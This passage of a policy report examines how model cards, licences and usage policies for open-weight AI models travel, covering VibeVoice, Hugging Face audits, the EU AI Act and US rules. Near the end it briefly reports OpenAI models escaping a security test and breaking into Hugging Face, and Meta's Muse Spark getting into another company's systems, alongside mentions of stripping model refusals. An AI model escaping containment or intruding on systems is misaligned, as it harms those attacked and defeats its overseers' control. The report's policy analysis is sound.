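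The old card included a request that users get consent before copying someone's voice, which helped only if they read and respected it. The new model is missing a part, so even a user who has never seen the card can't simply supply a recording of a neighbour to copy their voice. Shared copies lack that part too, so the restriction also applies to them.

Users who need a different voice must contact Microsoft's team, which can ask questions before agreeing. The company handles its hosted speech models similarly. The *MAI Voice 2 Model Card* says the model can clone a voice from a clip of five to 60 seconds, but customers need Microsoft's approval and must upload a recorded statement of consent from the speaker. The first VibeVoice card also called for recorded consent, but Microsoft had no opportunity to ask for the recording.

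The design change has limits. A fraudster who doesn't need to sound like a particular person can use a preset voice. A determined engineer may find a way around the restriction, and Microsoft added a line to the card against circumventing safeguards. The new model is still under the MIT licence, so this line is as doubtful as the card's other restrictions. Microsoft also kept the phrases "not intended or licensed" and "prohibited by MIT License", and its list of excluded uses still includes unsupported languages. The card describes the model as trained only on English, so on a literal reading the release is not licensed for the German and Japanese voices that Microsoft invites people to try.

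The change also did not affect the earlier models. Someone who wants to clone a voice can download the 2025 version instead of VibeVoice-Realtime, either from the community project or, for the smaller model, from Microsoft.

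## Hugging Face: what studies of model cards and licences have measured

Most of the documents in the earlier cases reached developers through Hugging Face, which hosted about 2.7 million public model repositories in February 2026. A repository is the folder of files for one model, and the model card is its front page. Hugging Face stores cards and licence labels in a standard format, so researchers can collect them in bulk. They have counted how many cards mention risks, how often developers copy those passages, and how many licence terms remain when someone builds on a model. They know much less about whether these documents change what people do.

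### How Hugging Face carries guidance

A model card's header has labels for details such as the licence, the training data and the model the developer started from. Below the header, developers can write what they like. Hugging Face offers a template with sections on bias, risks and limitations, but Chae and colleagues note that these sections are optional and often underdeveloped.

Developers declare a licence by putting its name in the card's header. Hugging Face's policy also calls for the full licence text, but the platform doesn't enforce this. Jewitt and colleagues found that 97% of the models and datasets in their sample gave licence information in the card, and 3% in a separate licence file. Anyone who copies just the weights therefore usually doesn't get the licence or the warnings.

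A repository owner can also gate the files, so that visitors must log in and accept conditions before downloading them. If the conditions include following a responsible-use guide, accepting them may turn the guide's advice into a contract, but only for the people who accept. A permissive licence on the same model may still undercut that contract, as it does Ai2's guidelines. Gating also gives the provider a list of the people who accepted, which is useful for warning them about a flaw discovered later, whereas an open page shows the provider little more than a download count.

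Hugging Face can also remove a model even if the uploader has no agreement with the model's original developer. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), it removed models relating to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in both 2022 and 2023, including one named "XiJinPing Singing". Its staff publicly explained one removal by citing a section of the underlying project's licence. A licence term can therefore have an effect without a lawsuit if the platform chooses to act on it. But removals at the request of others seem to have been rare. By November 2023, Hugging Face's public list of requests from governments and companies had 10 entries, when the site held well over 100,000 models.

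### How many cards mention risks

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the first large audit, examined the 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2022, when the site was much smaller than it is now. About 43% had a card, but these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers, two of whom worked at Hugging Face, used keywords to identify the sections in each of the 32,111 cards. They found a training section in 74.3% and a limitations section in 17.4%. Among the 100 most-downloaded models with cards, 39% had a limitations section.

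In the top 100, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer such as "not intended for production", compared with 11.6% across all cards. Such a disclaimer may protect the developer, but it doesn't describe what goes wrong in production. Only 8.1% of the sections on intended uses covered improper or out-of-scope uses.

By July 2024 the site had ten times as many models. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, searched 461,181 cards for any section on risks, limitations, bias, ethics, misuse, out-of-scope uses or safety, and found that 14% had one. This is slightly lower than the 2022 figure for limitations alone, even though they searched for more kinds of section. The comparison is rough because the methods differ, but documentation had not improved as the site grew.

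The audits from 2026 concentrate on models that people use, and their results vary widely. Chae and colleagues found safety-related language in the cards of 376 of the 500 most-downloaded models, or 75.2%. A card qualified if it contained any word from a long list that included "synthetic", "interact" and "environment". The list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks included "capabilities", so a card that mentioned a model's coding capabilities would have been counted as covering those risks. The true share of cards that discuss safety is probably well below 75%.

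*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) probably erred in the other direction and undercounted what developers document. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model. The researchers used a tool to generate these lists for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool extracted limitations for about 17% of the models and a safety-risk assessment for about 10%. But it found a meaningful description for only 211 of the models, which is hard to believe given that people had chosen to download them. It seems to miss a lot of what developers write in ordinary prose.

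*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) graded a small, varied sample of 100 model cards on how completely they covered each topic. About 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses, while more than 90% covered the model's architecture.

| Audit | Sample | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, October 2022 | A section on limitations | 17.4% |
| Rao and colleagues | 461,181 cards, July 2024 | Any section related to risk | 14% |
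| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 cards | Any mention of out-of-scope uses | About 60% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models, January 2026 | At least one word from a safety list | 75.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, 2026 | Limitations that a tool could extract | About 17% |

Perhaps one model card in six on Hugging Face has a section on risks or limits. The share is higher among popular models, but nobody has a good estimate of how much higher.

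Within the top 500, Chae and colleagues found no relationship between a model's downloads and how much its card said about safety. The amount varied instead with who had developed the model. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the listed words, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. A developer choosing between Llama and Qwen therefore can't conclude that the model with fewer warnings has fewer risks.

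### Copied warnings

Rao and colleagues found a risk section in 64,116 cards, and 96% of these sections had exactly the same text as another card's. Removing the duplicates left 2,672 distinct sections across the site. Copying is more common than these figures show, because the researchers also noticed sections that people had copied with small changes.

People who fine-tune a model often keep the original card. Some of this copying is reasonable, because many of the original model's weaknesses remain. Rao and colleagues give the example of DistilBERT, a smaller language model that is derived from Google's BERT and has similar gender and racial biases. Repeating BERT's warning about those biases is more useful than deleting it.

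The copied text becomes misleading when the new developer has changed something it describes. If fine-tuning has removed a model's refusals, a card with the original refusal scores describes a protection the model no longer has. The card for the repackaged VibeVoice had the same problem with a statement about the provider, because it still said that "we" logged requests. An audit that checks only for a risk section would count all of these cards as documented.

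Software can also fill in a section without anyone thinking about it. Liang and colleagues found 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, and automated training tools had written about 85% of them. This works well for carbon emissions, because the tool can estimate the figure, but a tool can't easily detect a developer's plan to offer the model to hospitals.

### Whether better cards change anyone's behaviour

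Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment on 42 fairly popular models with little or no documentation. A Hugging Face employee wrote a detailed card for each, averaging about 600 words and taking 40 minutes. The researchers compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after this change with those of 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

Liang and colleagues added the cards in two batches, a week apart. In the batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29%, with a margin of error from about 11% to 47%, while the comparison models showed no significant change. In the batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, almost the same as the 2.4% for the comparison models. They suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. That is possible, but the experiment as a whole gives only weak evidence that a better card attracts users.

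Popular models tend to have longer model cards. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, studied 66,909 models that had been online for at least six months and had at least two likes. The median card length was 451 words for the top tenth by downloads, compared with 234 for the bottom 80%. Card length was the most informative of the features the researchers used to predict popularity. But a well-known company is likely to have many users and staff to write documentation, so length itself may not attract people. A long card may also consist mostly of code examples and links. Of the 18 popular cards the researchers read, 12 had a section on uses, limitations or risks.

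Downloads are also a poor measure of whether a warning works. Someone planning a diagnostic tool who reads that a model is unsuitable for medicine ought to choose another one, so a warning that works can reduce downloads. An increase could mean that more people understood the model or that the page looked more professional.

Of these studies, the one by Rao and colleagues came closest to testing warnings. They built RiskRAG, a system that drafts risk reports. It collects risks from the cards of similar models and from a database of real incidents, then links them to specific uses and suggests ways to reduce them. The researchers asked 38 AI developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two similar models for a realistic job, such as subtitling broadcasts. Participants first chose using short descriptions. They then read about a related incident, such as a speech model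 that had invented violent language during pauses, and risk information about both models, after which they could change their choice. Each participant did this once with the risk sections of ordinary model cards and once with RiskRAG's reports.

76% of developers and 62% of designers changed their choice after reading ordinary model cards, compared with 82% and 70% after reading RiskRAG's reports. Media professionals did not switch more often with RiskRAG's reports. Developers and designers also explained their choices better after reading them, and developers named more risks and mitigations.

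The 76% figure doesn't prove that ordinary model cards are very persuasive, because participants read about the incident at the same time and the researchers had invited them to reconsider. The researchers had also picked models of similar quality, so participants lost nothing by switching. The experiment had no group that reconsidered without seeing a card, so it can't show how many people would have switched anyway. The comparison between the two kinds of report is more reliable, and it found a small difference in switching. The study has better evidence about reasoning, since people who read specific warnings tied to a particular use thought of more things that could go wrong.

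The participants were also doing a task that required them to read the material. A developer in a hurry may never scroll down to the risk section, and none of these studies measured how many developers reach it. The studies also didn't follow developers after a download to see whether they added a filter, dropped a risky plan or caused less harm. Chae and colleagues list this as an open question and propose comparing rates of misuse between well-documented and poorly documented models, and running controlled experiments on developers. The comparison would be difficult because most misuse happens on private copies and well-documented models tend to come from particular companies.

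### What happens to licence terms

Researchers have been able to trace licences more easily than warnings, because they can compare a model's licence with the licence on whatever someone builds from it. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* compared the licences of 6,999 models with those of about 136,000 software projects on GitHub whose Python code loaded them. The licences were incompatible in 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a project. Most of these conflicts involved a model with a special machine-learning licence, such as Llama's or a RAIL, in a project with a permissive licence.

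The 35.5% figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. The rate fell to 3.2% when the researchers applied compatibility rules associated with the European Commission, which were not designed for AI licences, and to 1.1% under rules from another academic study. The 35.5% figure is more relevant to use restrictions, since the other rules mostly don't cover them, but it isn't a count of proven violations.

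Code that loads a model by its Hugging Face name often downloads the weights when someone runs it, so the project itself may contain no copy, and its permissive licence may cover only its own code. A user might still have to accept Meta's terms before downloading the weights. However, someone who reads only the project's licence would have no reason to expect a list of forbidden uses, which is a problem for guidance even if no one has broken a rule.

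Carelessness probably explains more of the losses than deliberate evasion. The researchers' software could find a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and projects, so most developers could have complied by choosing a different licence. "Copyleft" licences require people to share modified versions on the same terms. Projects using models with these licences kept a licence of that kind in 25.3% of cases, compared with 0.4% for machine-learning licences. Programmers have known copyleft for decades, which may be why they respected it more often than the newer AI licences.

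Licence terms also disappear as people modify models on Hugging Face itself. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* counted 162 types of licence on the site and found that when licences changed between a model and its descendants, they mostly moved from restrictive or commercial licences towards permissive and copyleft ones. Seven of the eight licences that developers were most likely to move away from were versions of Llama's or Gemma's terms, or other licences with restrictions.

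Even models labelled with permissive licences often lack the licence text. Jewitt and colleagues checked 4,077 models labelled with one of three such licences (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD). Only 4.2% included the full licence text, and 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed organisations, seven (1.5%) had both. A popular model for comparing sentences, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had no full licence text, so developers of the 907 applications that used it had none to pass on.

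The researchers use the term "permissive-washing" for labelling work as free to use without supplying the documents that support the label. They warn that people who rely on such a label could be infringing copyright. The practical danger seems smaller than that, since a company that labelled its own model "Apache 2.0" would probably struggle to convince a court that nobody had permission to use it. The finding matters more as evidence of how people treat documents. Of the software projects in the same audit, 74.2% had both the licence text and a copyright notice. Developers mostly supply what users of each site expect, which is a separate licence file on GitHub and a label in the card on Hugging Face.

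### The case for combining cards, policies and licences

Chae and colleagues draw on evidence like this to argue that model cards alone can't govern open models, because a card can inform people but can't define unacceptable conduct or settle who is responsible for what. They want each release to have a card for information, an acceptable use policy for norms and a licence for legal force, with each document referring to the others. Most releases lack an acceptable use policy, and some, like Qwen's, have one that conflicts with the licence.

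The proposed "safety card" is much more detailed than most current cards. Developers would list the models that influenced theirs, including any that generated its training data or judged its answers, because a model trained on another system's answers may have picked up that system's blind spots. They would also report what happened when testers tried tricks such as role-play or gradually escalating requests, rather than give only a general disclaimer. Anyone who modified the model would have to update the card and repeat the safety tests.

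The audits support the view that risk documentation is poor, since most cards lack a risk section and most of the existing sections are copies. They give less support to the proposed solution, a revised Apache licence that would require users to pass the card on, because people already lose the terms that licences require them to keep. The requirement might make it easier for a court to act against someone who dropped the card, but the card still might not reach the next developer.

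Another difficulty is the length of the safety card, which has nine parts and dozens of boxes to tick. A hobbyist who has fine-tuned a model over a weekend is unlikely to run all the tests. One of the developers who helped Rao and colleagues design their reports pointed out that "people have short attention spans," and the developers wanted something short, with the most serious risks first and examples from real uses.

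Chae and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They acknowledge that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to help consumers, but reply that model cards are for technically capable readers. The readers may be technically capable, but so are the writers, and nearly all of the writers who included a risk section used text that also appeared on another card. The template includes an instruction not to copy the original card word for word, but somebody would have to check that writers follow it.

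Chae and colleagues also suggest measures that Hugging Face itself could take, and these look more promising. Besides download prompts and removals, it could give well-documented models a badge or rank them higher in search results. The difference between GitHub and Hugging Face suggests that developers follow the habits a platform encourages, although software projects and models differ in other ways.

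The platform could also carry safety information from a model to its descendants automatically, which Chae and colleagues leave to future work. The card's header already has a field for naming the original model. In August 2025, 29.6% of the models on the site had this field filled in, according to Jewitt and colleagues. Some of the others were original models and had nothing to enter, but a developer like C can leave the field empty, and D would then still have no link to A's warnings.

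## The European Union: documentation accepted in place of use restrictions

Hugging Face lets developers decide how much to write about a model's limits, but the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires many providers to document their models for regulators and downstream developers. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence can avoid much of this work if it publishes some basic information about using the model. The exemption allows few use restrictions, so providers have a legal reason to put their warnings in a document that doesn't bind users.

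### What the exemption removes

The Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and serve as the basis for many products, began to apply on 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. Under the *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission considers this amount of training typical of a model with about a billion parameters. A model that can do only one narrow task does not count. The Commission gives text-to-speech models as an example, so VibeVoice is probably outside these rules.

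A table in Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* shows which duties the exemption removes and which it leaves in place. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks specific to the most advanced models.

| Duty | Exempt open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office | No | Yes |
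| Give information to developers who build the model into their systems | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |

The Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open models help research and innovation, and that providers who publish the weights, the architecture and information about usage are already fairly transparent. But published weights reveal little about the training data or how the provider respected copyright, so the last two duties in the table still apply.

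The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) is part of a voluntary code that providers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must normally answer a developer's request for necessary information within 14 days, but this commitment does not cover exempt models. A hospital that builds on an exempt model, for example, must rely on what the provider chose to publish.

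To qualify for the exemption, the provider must publish at least the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and the information a developer needs to build it into a system. A good model card contains all of this. Users do not have to follow the card, but a provider that leaves out the required information loses the exemption and must give the AI Office the full documentation.

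The Commission wants this information so that people can put the model to practical use, and the minimum it requires does not include out-of-scope uses or ways to prevent misuse. A card that describes a model's languages and its weakness at arithmetic but omits impersonation could still qualify. Providers without the exemption must also describe the model's intended tasks and any acceptable use policies to developers, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions.

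The Act also does little to keep a card attached to a model. In the earlier example, C fine-tuned A's model and uploaded it without the documents. The Commission would treat C as the provider of a new model only if the change was significant, and its rough test is whether C used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Most fine-tuning uses far less. Even above that threshold, C would have to document only its own changes. Recital 89 encourages, but does not require, developers of free and open-source AI components other than general-purpose models to use model cards.

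### Models with systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a smaller model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones. Once a provider knows that its model will cross the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and other attacks.

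The provider of an open-weight model can do some of this work before release, as OpenAI did when it trained gpt-oss to be dangerous. Monitoring the model afterwards is harder. At a July 2026 meeting, the AI Office told signatories that analysing how people use a model can form part of a provider's monitoring, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). The provider of an open-weight model can't analyse how people use private copies. The EU therefore accepts public documentation in place of other duties only for less advanced models.

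### How many restrictions a licence may contain

The Act requires a licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, but it does not explain how freely. In paragraph 80 of its guidelines, the European Commission takes a strict view. The licence should permit use "without any restrictions" except those that ensure attribution or require people to share the model, or what they make from it, on the same or comparable terms. Paragraph 83 gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

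- limits to research or non-commercial use
- bans on distributing the model or its components
- a requirement for an extra licence above a certain number of users
- a requirement for a separate commercial licence for particular uses

Paragraph 84 allows a licensor to include "specific, safety-oriented terms" that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, although paragraph 80 seems to rule out such restrictions. The terms must be proportionate to the risk, rest on objective criteria and not unfairly target particular groups of users.

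Paragraphs 80 and 84 conflict if read literally, because a ban on weapons work has nothing to do with attribution or sharing. The more plausible reading treats paragraph 80 as the general rule and paragraph 84 as a narrow exception. Paragraph 84 supports this reading by saying that the licence must "generally" permit use for any purpose. Paragraph 80 could instead be read as covering only the provider's intellectual property rights, so that a safety term could still bind users as a contract promise, but the Commission discusses both kinds of term as parts of the same licence.

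Relying on the exception is still risky. It doesn't appear in the Act's description of a qualifying licence, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines don't bind providers, although it will base its enforcement on them. The Commission could accept a provider's carefully drafted safety term, and the court could later rule that the Act doesn't allow it.

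The Commission is more lenient than the Open Source Initiative because it accepts some safety terms, while the Initiative allows no restrictions on use. The Commission also asks for less openness about training, since the EU exemption requires only the public summary of training content.

### Apache, RAIL and Llama under the guidelines

Apache 2.0 easily meets the licence condition, because its requirement to keep notices is a form of attribution. Gemma 4 and gpt-oss are both released under Apache 2.0, so they meet the condition too. OpenAI also requires gpt-oss users to obey the law, but this restricts almost nothing that was permitted before.

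Longer lists of discouraged uses could be hard to justify if they became binding. If a company required people to accept a list like Ai2's, which disallows political campaigning, before downloading a general-purpose model, it would have to argue that campaigning poses a significant risk and that a complete ban is proportionate. It would not have to argue this if it published the same list as advice.

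RAIL licences are harder to judge because each has its own restrictions. BLOOM's ban on predicting whether a person will commit a crime is specific and obviously connected to fundamental rights. Its ban on spreading verifiably false information is less likely to be accepted, since the danger depends on what the information is and who receives it. Requiring users to pass the restrictions on need not disqualify a RAIL licence, because the Commission allows licences that require people to share on the same terms. It's unclear whether a provider would lose the whole exemption over one excessive restriction, though a cautious lawyer would probably assume that it could.

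Several use restrictions in Ai2's abandoned ImpACT licences, such as the one on live biometric identification for law enforcement, match the Commission's exception quite well. But the high-risk version also bans sharing, which would disqualify it from the exemption. A provider that wanted the exemption would therefore have to give up the most effective way of keeping its terms attached.

The Llama licence would fail to qualify even without its acceptable use policy, because of its commercial terms. Meta requires the largest companies to get a separate licence, which almost exactly matches the Commission's example of a disqualifying user threshold. The Commission also says that safeguards on access must not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin, and Meta withholds some Llama models from licensees based in the EU.

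The exemption also requires the model to be free of charge. The Commission counts a licence as monetisation if it is free for academics but not for businesses, or if it charges above a certain scale. If the "limited commercial terms" for Muse Spark Open require some developers to pay, Meta cannot claim the exemption for that model either.

Providers that gate their downloads may verify users for security, but the Commission treats collecting personal data for any other purpose as it would treat charging a price. A provider could probably keep a list of addresses to warn people about a dangerous flaw, but it could lose the exemption if it used the list for marketing.

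### A warning in place of a prohibition

The copyright chapter of the Code of Practice has the clearest case of the EU accepting guidance in place of a use restriction. Measure 1.4 concerns the risk that a product built on a model will generate output that infringes copyright. All signatories commit to technical safeguards that prevent their models from reproducing protected training material in an infringing way. They must also tell users that infringing uses are forbidden, and how they do this depends on the model's licence.

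Ordinary providers must prohibit such uses in their acceptable use policy, terms and conditions, or an equivalent document. Providers that use a free and open-source licence need only "alert users to the prohibition" in the documentation accompanying the model. Under the clause, this must not affect the open-source nature of the licence.

COMMUNIA, an association that promotes the public domain, describes the prohibition in *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) as a contractual limitation that open-source providers "would not be able to introduce" in their licences. Without the alternative, a company that used Apache 2.0 would have had to change its licence or stay out of the copyright chapter.

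The independent experts who drafted the Code revised the surrounding measures several times. An early proposal would have required signatories to address infringement in products built on their models. AI companies and civil society groups objected, and COMMUNIA argued that such measures would in effect require filters on what people could generate. The next draft targeted output that resembled protected works, and the one after that targeted "memorisation", a model's ability to repeat its training data. The drafters dropped that term because it had no legal definition. They kept the lighter rule for open-source providers in the final version.

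Documentation can replace a use restriction here because copyright law already forbids the infringement. If D uses A's model to publish a copy of someone's novel, the novelist can sue D whether or not D saw A's warning. A loses only its own contract claim, and model providers have hardly ever used such claims. This reasoning doesn't apply to lawful uses that a provider dislikes. Google's old terms forbade sexual chatbots, for instance, but where such chatbots are legal, a warning on a model card couldn't cite any law against them.

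The alternative is also weak because C can delete the warning before D sees it. Even if the gpt-oss usage policy reached D, it would be a vague warning, because it refers only to "all applicable law" and does not mention copyright.

COMMUNIA's account is stricter than the Commission's guidelines, which came out eight days after the final Code. If an open-source licence can contain some safety terms, perhaps it could also prohibit copyright infringement. Infringement rarely threatens public safety, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property, so a provider could try to argue that the exception applies, though it wouldn't have to if it only issued a warning.

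### Excluding the EU market

A provider's statement can also decide who has duties under the Act, even though no user has agreed to it. Suppose A releases a model outside the EU, and D builds it into a product and sells it in Germany. The Commission would treat the model as having entered the EU market with the product, and A would normally be its provider. Under paragraph 59 of the guidelines, however, D becomes the model's provider instead if A has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including building the model into systems for the EU market.

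D would have to document how someone else had trained the model and summarise data it had never seen. It probably couldn't use the open-source exemption, since a licence that excludes the EU does not let everyone use and distribute the model. D's duties would come from the Act, so it could not avoid them by objecting, as it could in contract law, that it had never accepted A's terms. The guidelines don't cover the case where C had removed the exclusion before D obtained the files.

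A company can't easily exclude the EU while using a permissive licence. Apache 2.0 grants its permission worldwide, so a model card with that exclusion would contradict the licence, just as Microsoft's card for VibeVoice contradicted the MIT licence. The Commission would have good grounds to call the combined terms unclear.

Meta's exclusion of European licensees from some Llama models probably falls short as well. Meta still lets companies based elsewhere sell products built on those models in the EU, so it has not excluded the models' use there and would probably remain their provider under the Act. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

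### Intended purpose

Many of the Act's strictest rules concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Whether a system is high-risk often depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The rules for some of these systems have been delayed until December 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

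Suppose a company sells a general chatbot and writes in the instructions that it is not for recruitment. An employer then uses it to rank job applicants. By changing the intended purpose, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of one. The chatbot company would ordinarily have to give the employer technical information and other help, but it does not have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its chatbot into a high-risk system.

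Here, an instruction the employer never agreed to increases the employer's duties and reduces the company's. But the company can't rely on small print alone, because if its salespeople recommend the chatbot to recruiters, their statements also help define the chatbot's intended purpose.

The rule applies to systems, while most model cards describe models. If another developer builds a medical product with gpt-oss, that developer's instructions and advertising determine the product's purpose, not OpenAI's statement that gpt-oss is not intended for diagnosis. The statement could still matter under laws that the Commission's guidelines do not cover, such as those on product liability.

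### Marking AI-generated content

Since August 2026 the Act has required providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) define what this duty covers. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the rules apply to certain systems but do not explicitly apply to general-purpose models. Reed Smith (2026), another law firm, says that an open-source system has to comply but an open-source component, such as a model on its own, does not.

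If Microsoft published only the weights of a speech model and a developer turned them into a podcast app for the EU market, the marking duty would therefore fall on the developer, not Microsoft, because the developer controls the finished product and can add the marks. The developer couldn't escape the duty by saying that the model card never mentioned marking.

A voluntary code on AI-generated content, separate from the one for general-purpose models, describes how to comply. PPC Land (2026) reports that signatories must mark most content with both signed metadata (information attached to the file) and a watermark people can't perceive. They must also offer a tool for detecting the marks, normally free of charge. Text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough for passages longer than 200 tokens (a few paragraphs).

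The drafters had considered asking more of open-weight models. The first draft suggested building marks into the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. Unlike VibeVoice's marks, these would not have depended on separate software that users can remove. The second draft, in March 2026, was more lenient towards model providers, as the title of Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers* indicates. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, listed the requirements for open-weight models among four areas that needed strengthening. The final code is voluntary and only encourages model providers to add marks at the level of the model, according to Slaughter and May (2026).

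This code relies on contract terms more than Measure 1.4 does. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, reports that signatories must add terms that forbid users from deliberately stripping the metadata from AI-generated content. A company with an Apache-licensed system would have trouble doing this, because the licence already allows people to change the software, including the part that adds the metadata. A warning like the one in Measure 1.4 would fit the licence better.

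Statements about where people may use a system can also matter. Reed Smith notes that a provider outside the EU should not acquire marking duties merely because of incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use there. A provider that has clearly forbidden use in the EU has a stronger case that such use is unauthorised.

### Enforcement by late 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a provider to recall a model. Recalling an open-weight model would have the same limits as Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice.

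The Commission's best-known inquiries so far concern other matters. In November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred and how the companies had changed their practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Several civil society groups and researchers, along with two members of the European Parliament, urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. The Commission does not appear to have penalised any provider for wrongly claiming the open-source exemption, or to have revised its 2025 guidelines on it. Nobody has therefore tested in practice how far paragraph 84 extends.

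Measure 1.4 applies only to companies that have signed the copyright chapter of the Code for general-purpose models. The first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Google and Microsoft but not Alibaba. Meta had announced that it would not sign. Xinhua reported that more than 180 organisations have signed the newer code on AI-generated content, but signing that code does not commit a company to Measure 1.4.

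A company that does not sign the Code for general-purpose models still has to comply with the Act. The European Commission expects it to explain what it does instead, for example by comparing its own measures with those in the Code, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information. Signatories can expect the Commission to focus on whether they keep their commitments, and it may take those commitments into account when setting a fine. An open-source provider that has signed the copyright chapter commits, among other things, to including the copyright warning in the model's documentation.

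## United States regulators: required disclosure and penalties for false statements

The US government has no equivalent of the EU's documentation duties for open models. Federal agencies have studied open weights, drafted advice and set up a voluntary review that reportedly excludes open models. California has gone further by requiring the most advanced developers to publish safety information, and it can fine the largest of them for false statements. To stop people removing AI labels, the state first relied on licences, then switched mostly to notices within two months of the rule taking effect. Older laws on consumer deception and medical devices can also give a model card legal consequences.

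### Federal advice and a voluntary review

Meta had described its Llama policy to the NTIA as a safeguard. In a July 2024 report on open-weight models, the agency recommended monitoring the evidence rather than restricting releases immediately, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. A Stanford-led policy brief had similarly argued that governments should consider marginal risk, the danger an open release adds to what people can already do with closed models or a web search.

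The same month, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, published draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. NIST advised developers to predict how people might misuse a model, measure the risk and decide before release whether their safeguards were adequate. It issued a second draft in January 2025, a few days before President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for this work. The guidance was still a draft, and even a final version would not have been binding.

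The federal review of 2026 is voluntary as well. In June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to develop a classified process for identifying the most capable models. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release. ComplexDiscovery notes that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval. The detailed guidelines are not public, but MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that they apparently exclude open-weight models. Cooley mentions press reports that suggest the same.

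Supporters of the exclusion can argue that a review would reveal little, because people can remove a model's safeguards after downloading it. They can add that a ban on a model that failed would be unenforceable, since law-abiding American companies would comply while people abroad kept their copies. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter asking the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They said that open weights increase competition and give defenders the same kind of tools as attackers. An incident that month gave them an example of defensive use. OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, which used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack because leading American closed models refused to process the evidence.

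MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, thinks the exclusion makes no sense. Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems during a security test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of a later version. MacCarthy sees that plan as no reason to test the later version less. For enforcement, US law can reach platforms like Hugging Face, where many people get open models, and the American cloud servers where many run them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, also called for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

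The argument about removable safeguards is weaker than it looks, because a government reviewer could test a model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. For an open-weight model, the weeks before release are the last chance to act on a bad result. MacCarthy replies instead that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, but this is less convincing, because the host of a closed model can at least close an offender's account. The difficulty of enforcing a ban is a better argument against bans than against a voluntary review, which can give a developer useful information before it decides whether to release the model.

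### California's licence rule and its replacement

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), providers must embed a hidden, machine-readable mark in AI-generated images, video and audio. The mark identifies the provider, the system and the date. The Act does not require marks in text, so it matters for image generators and speech models like VibeVoice but not for text models like gpt-oss.

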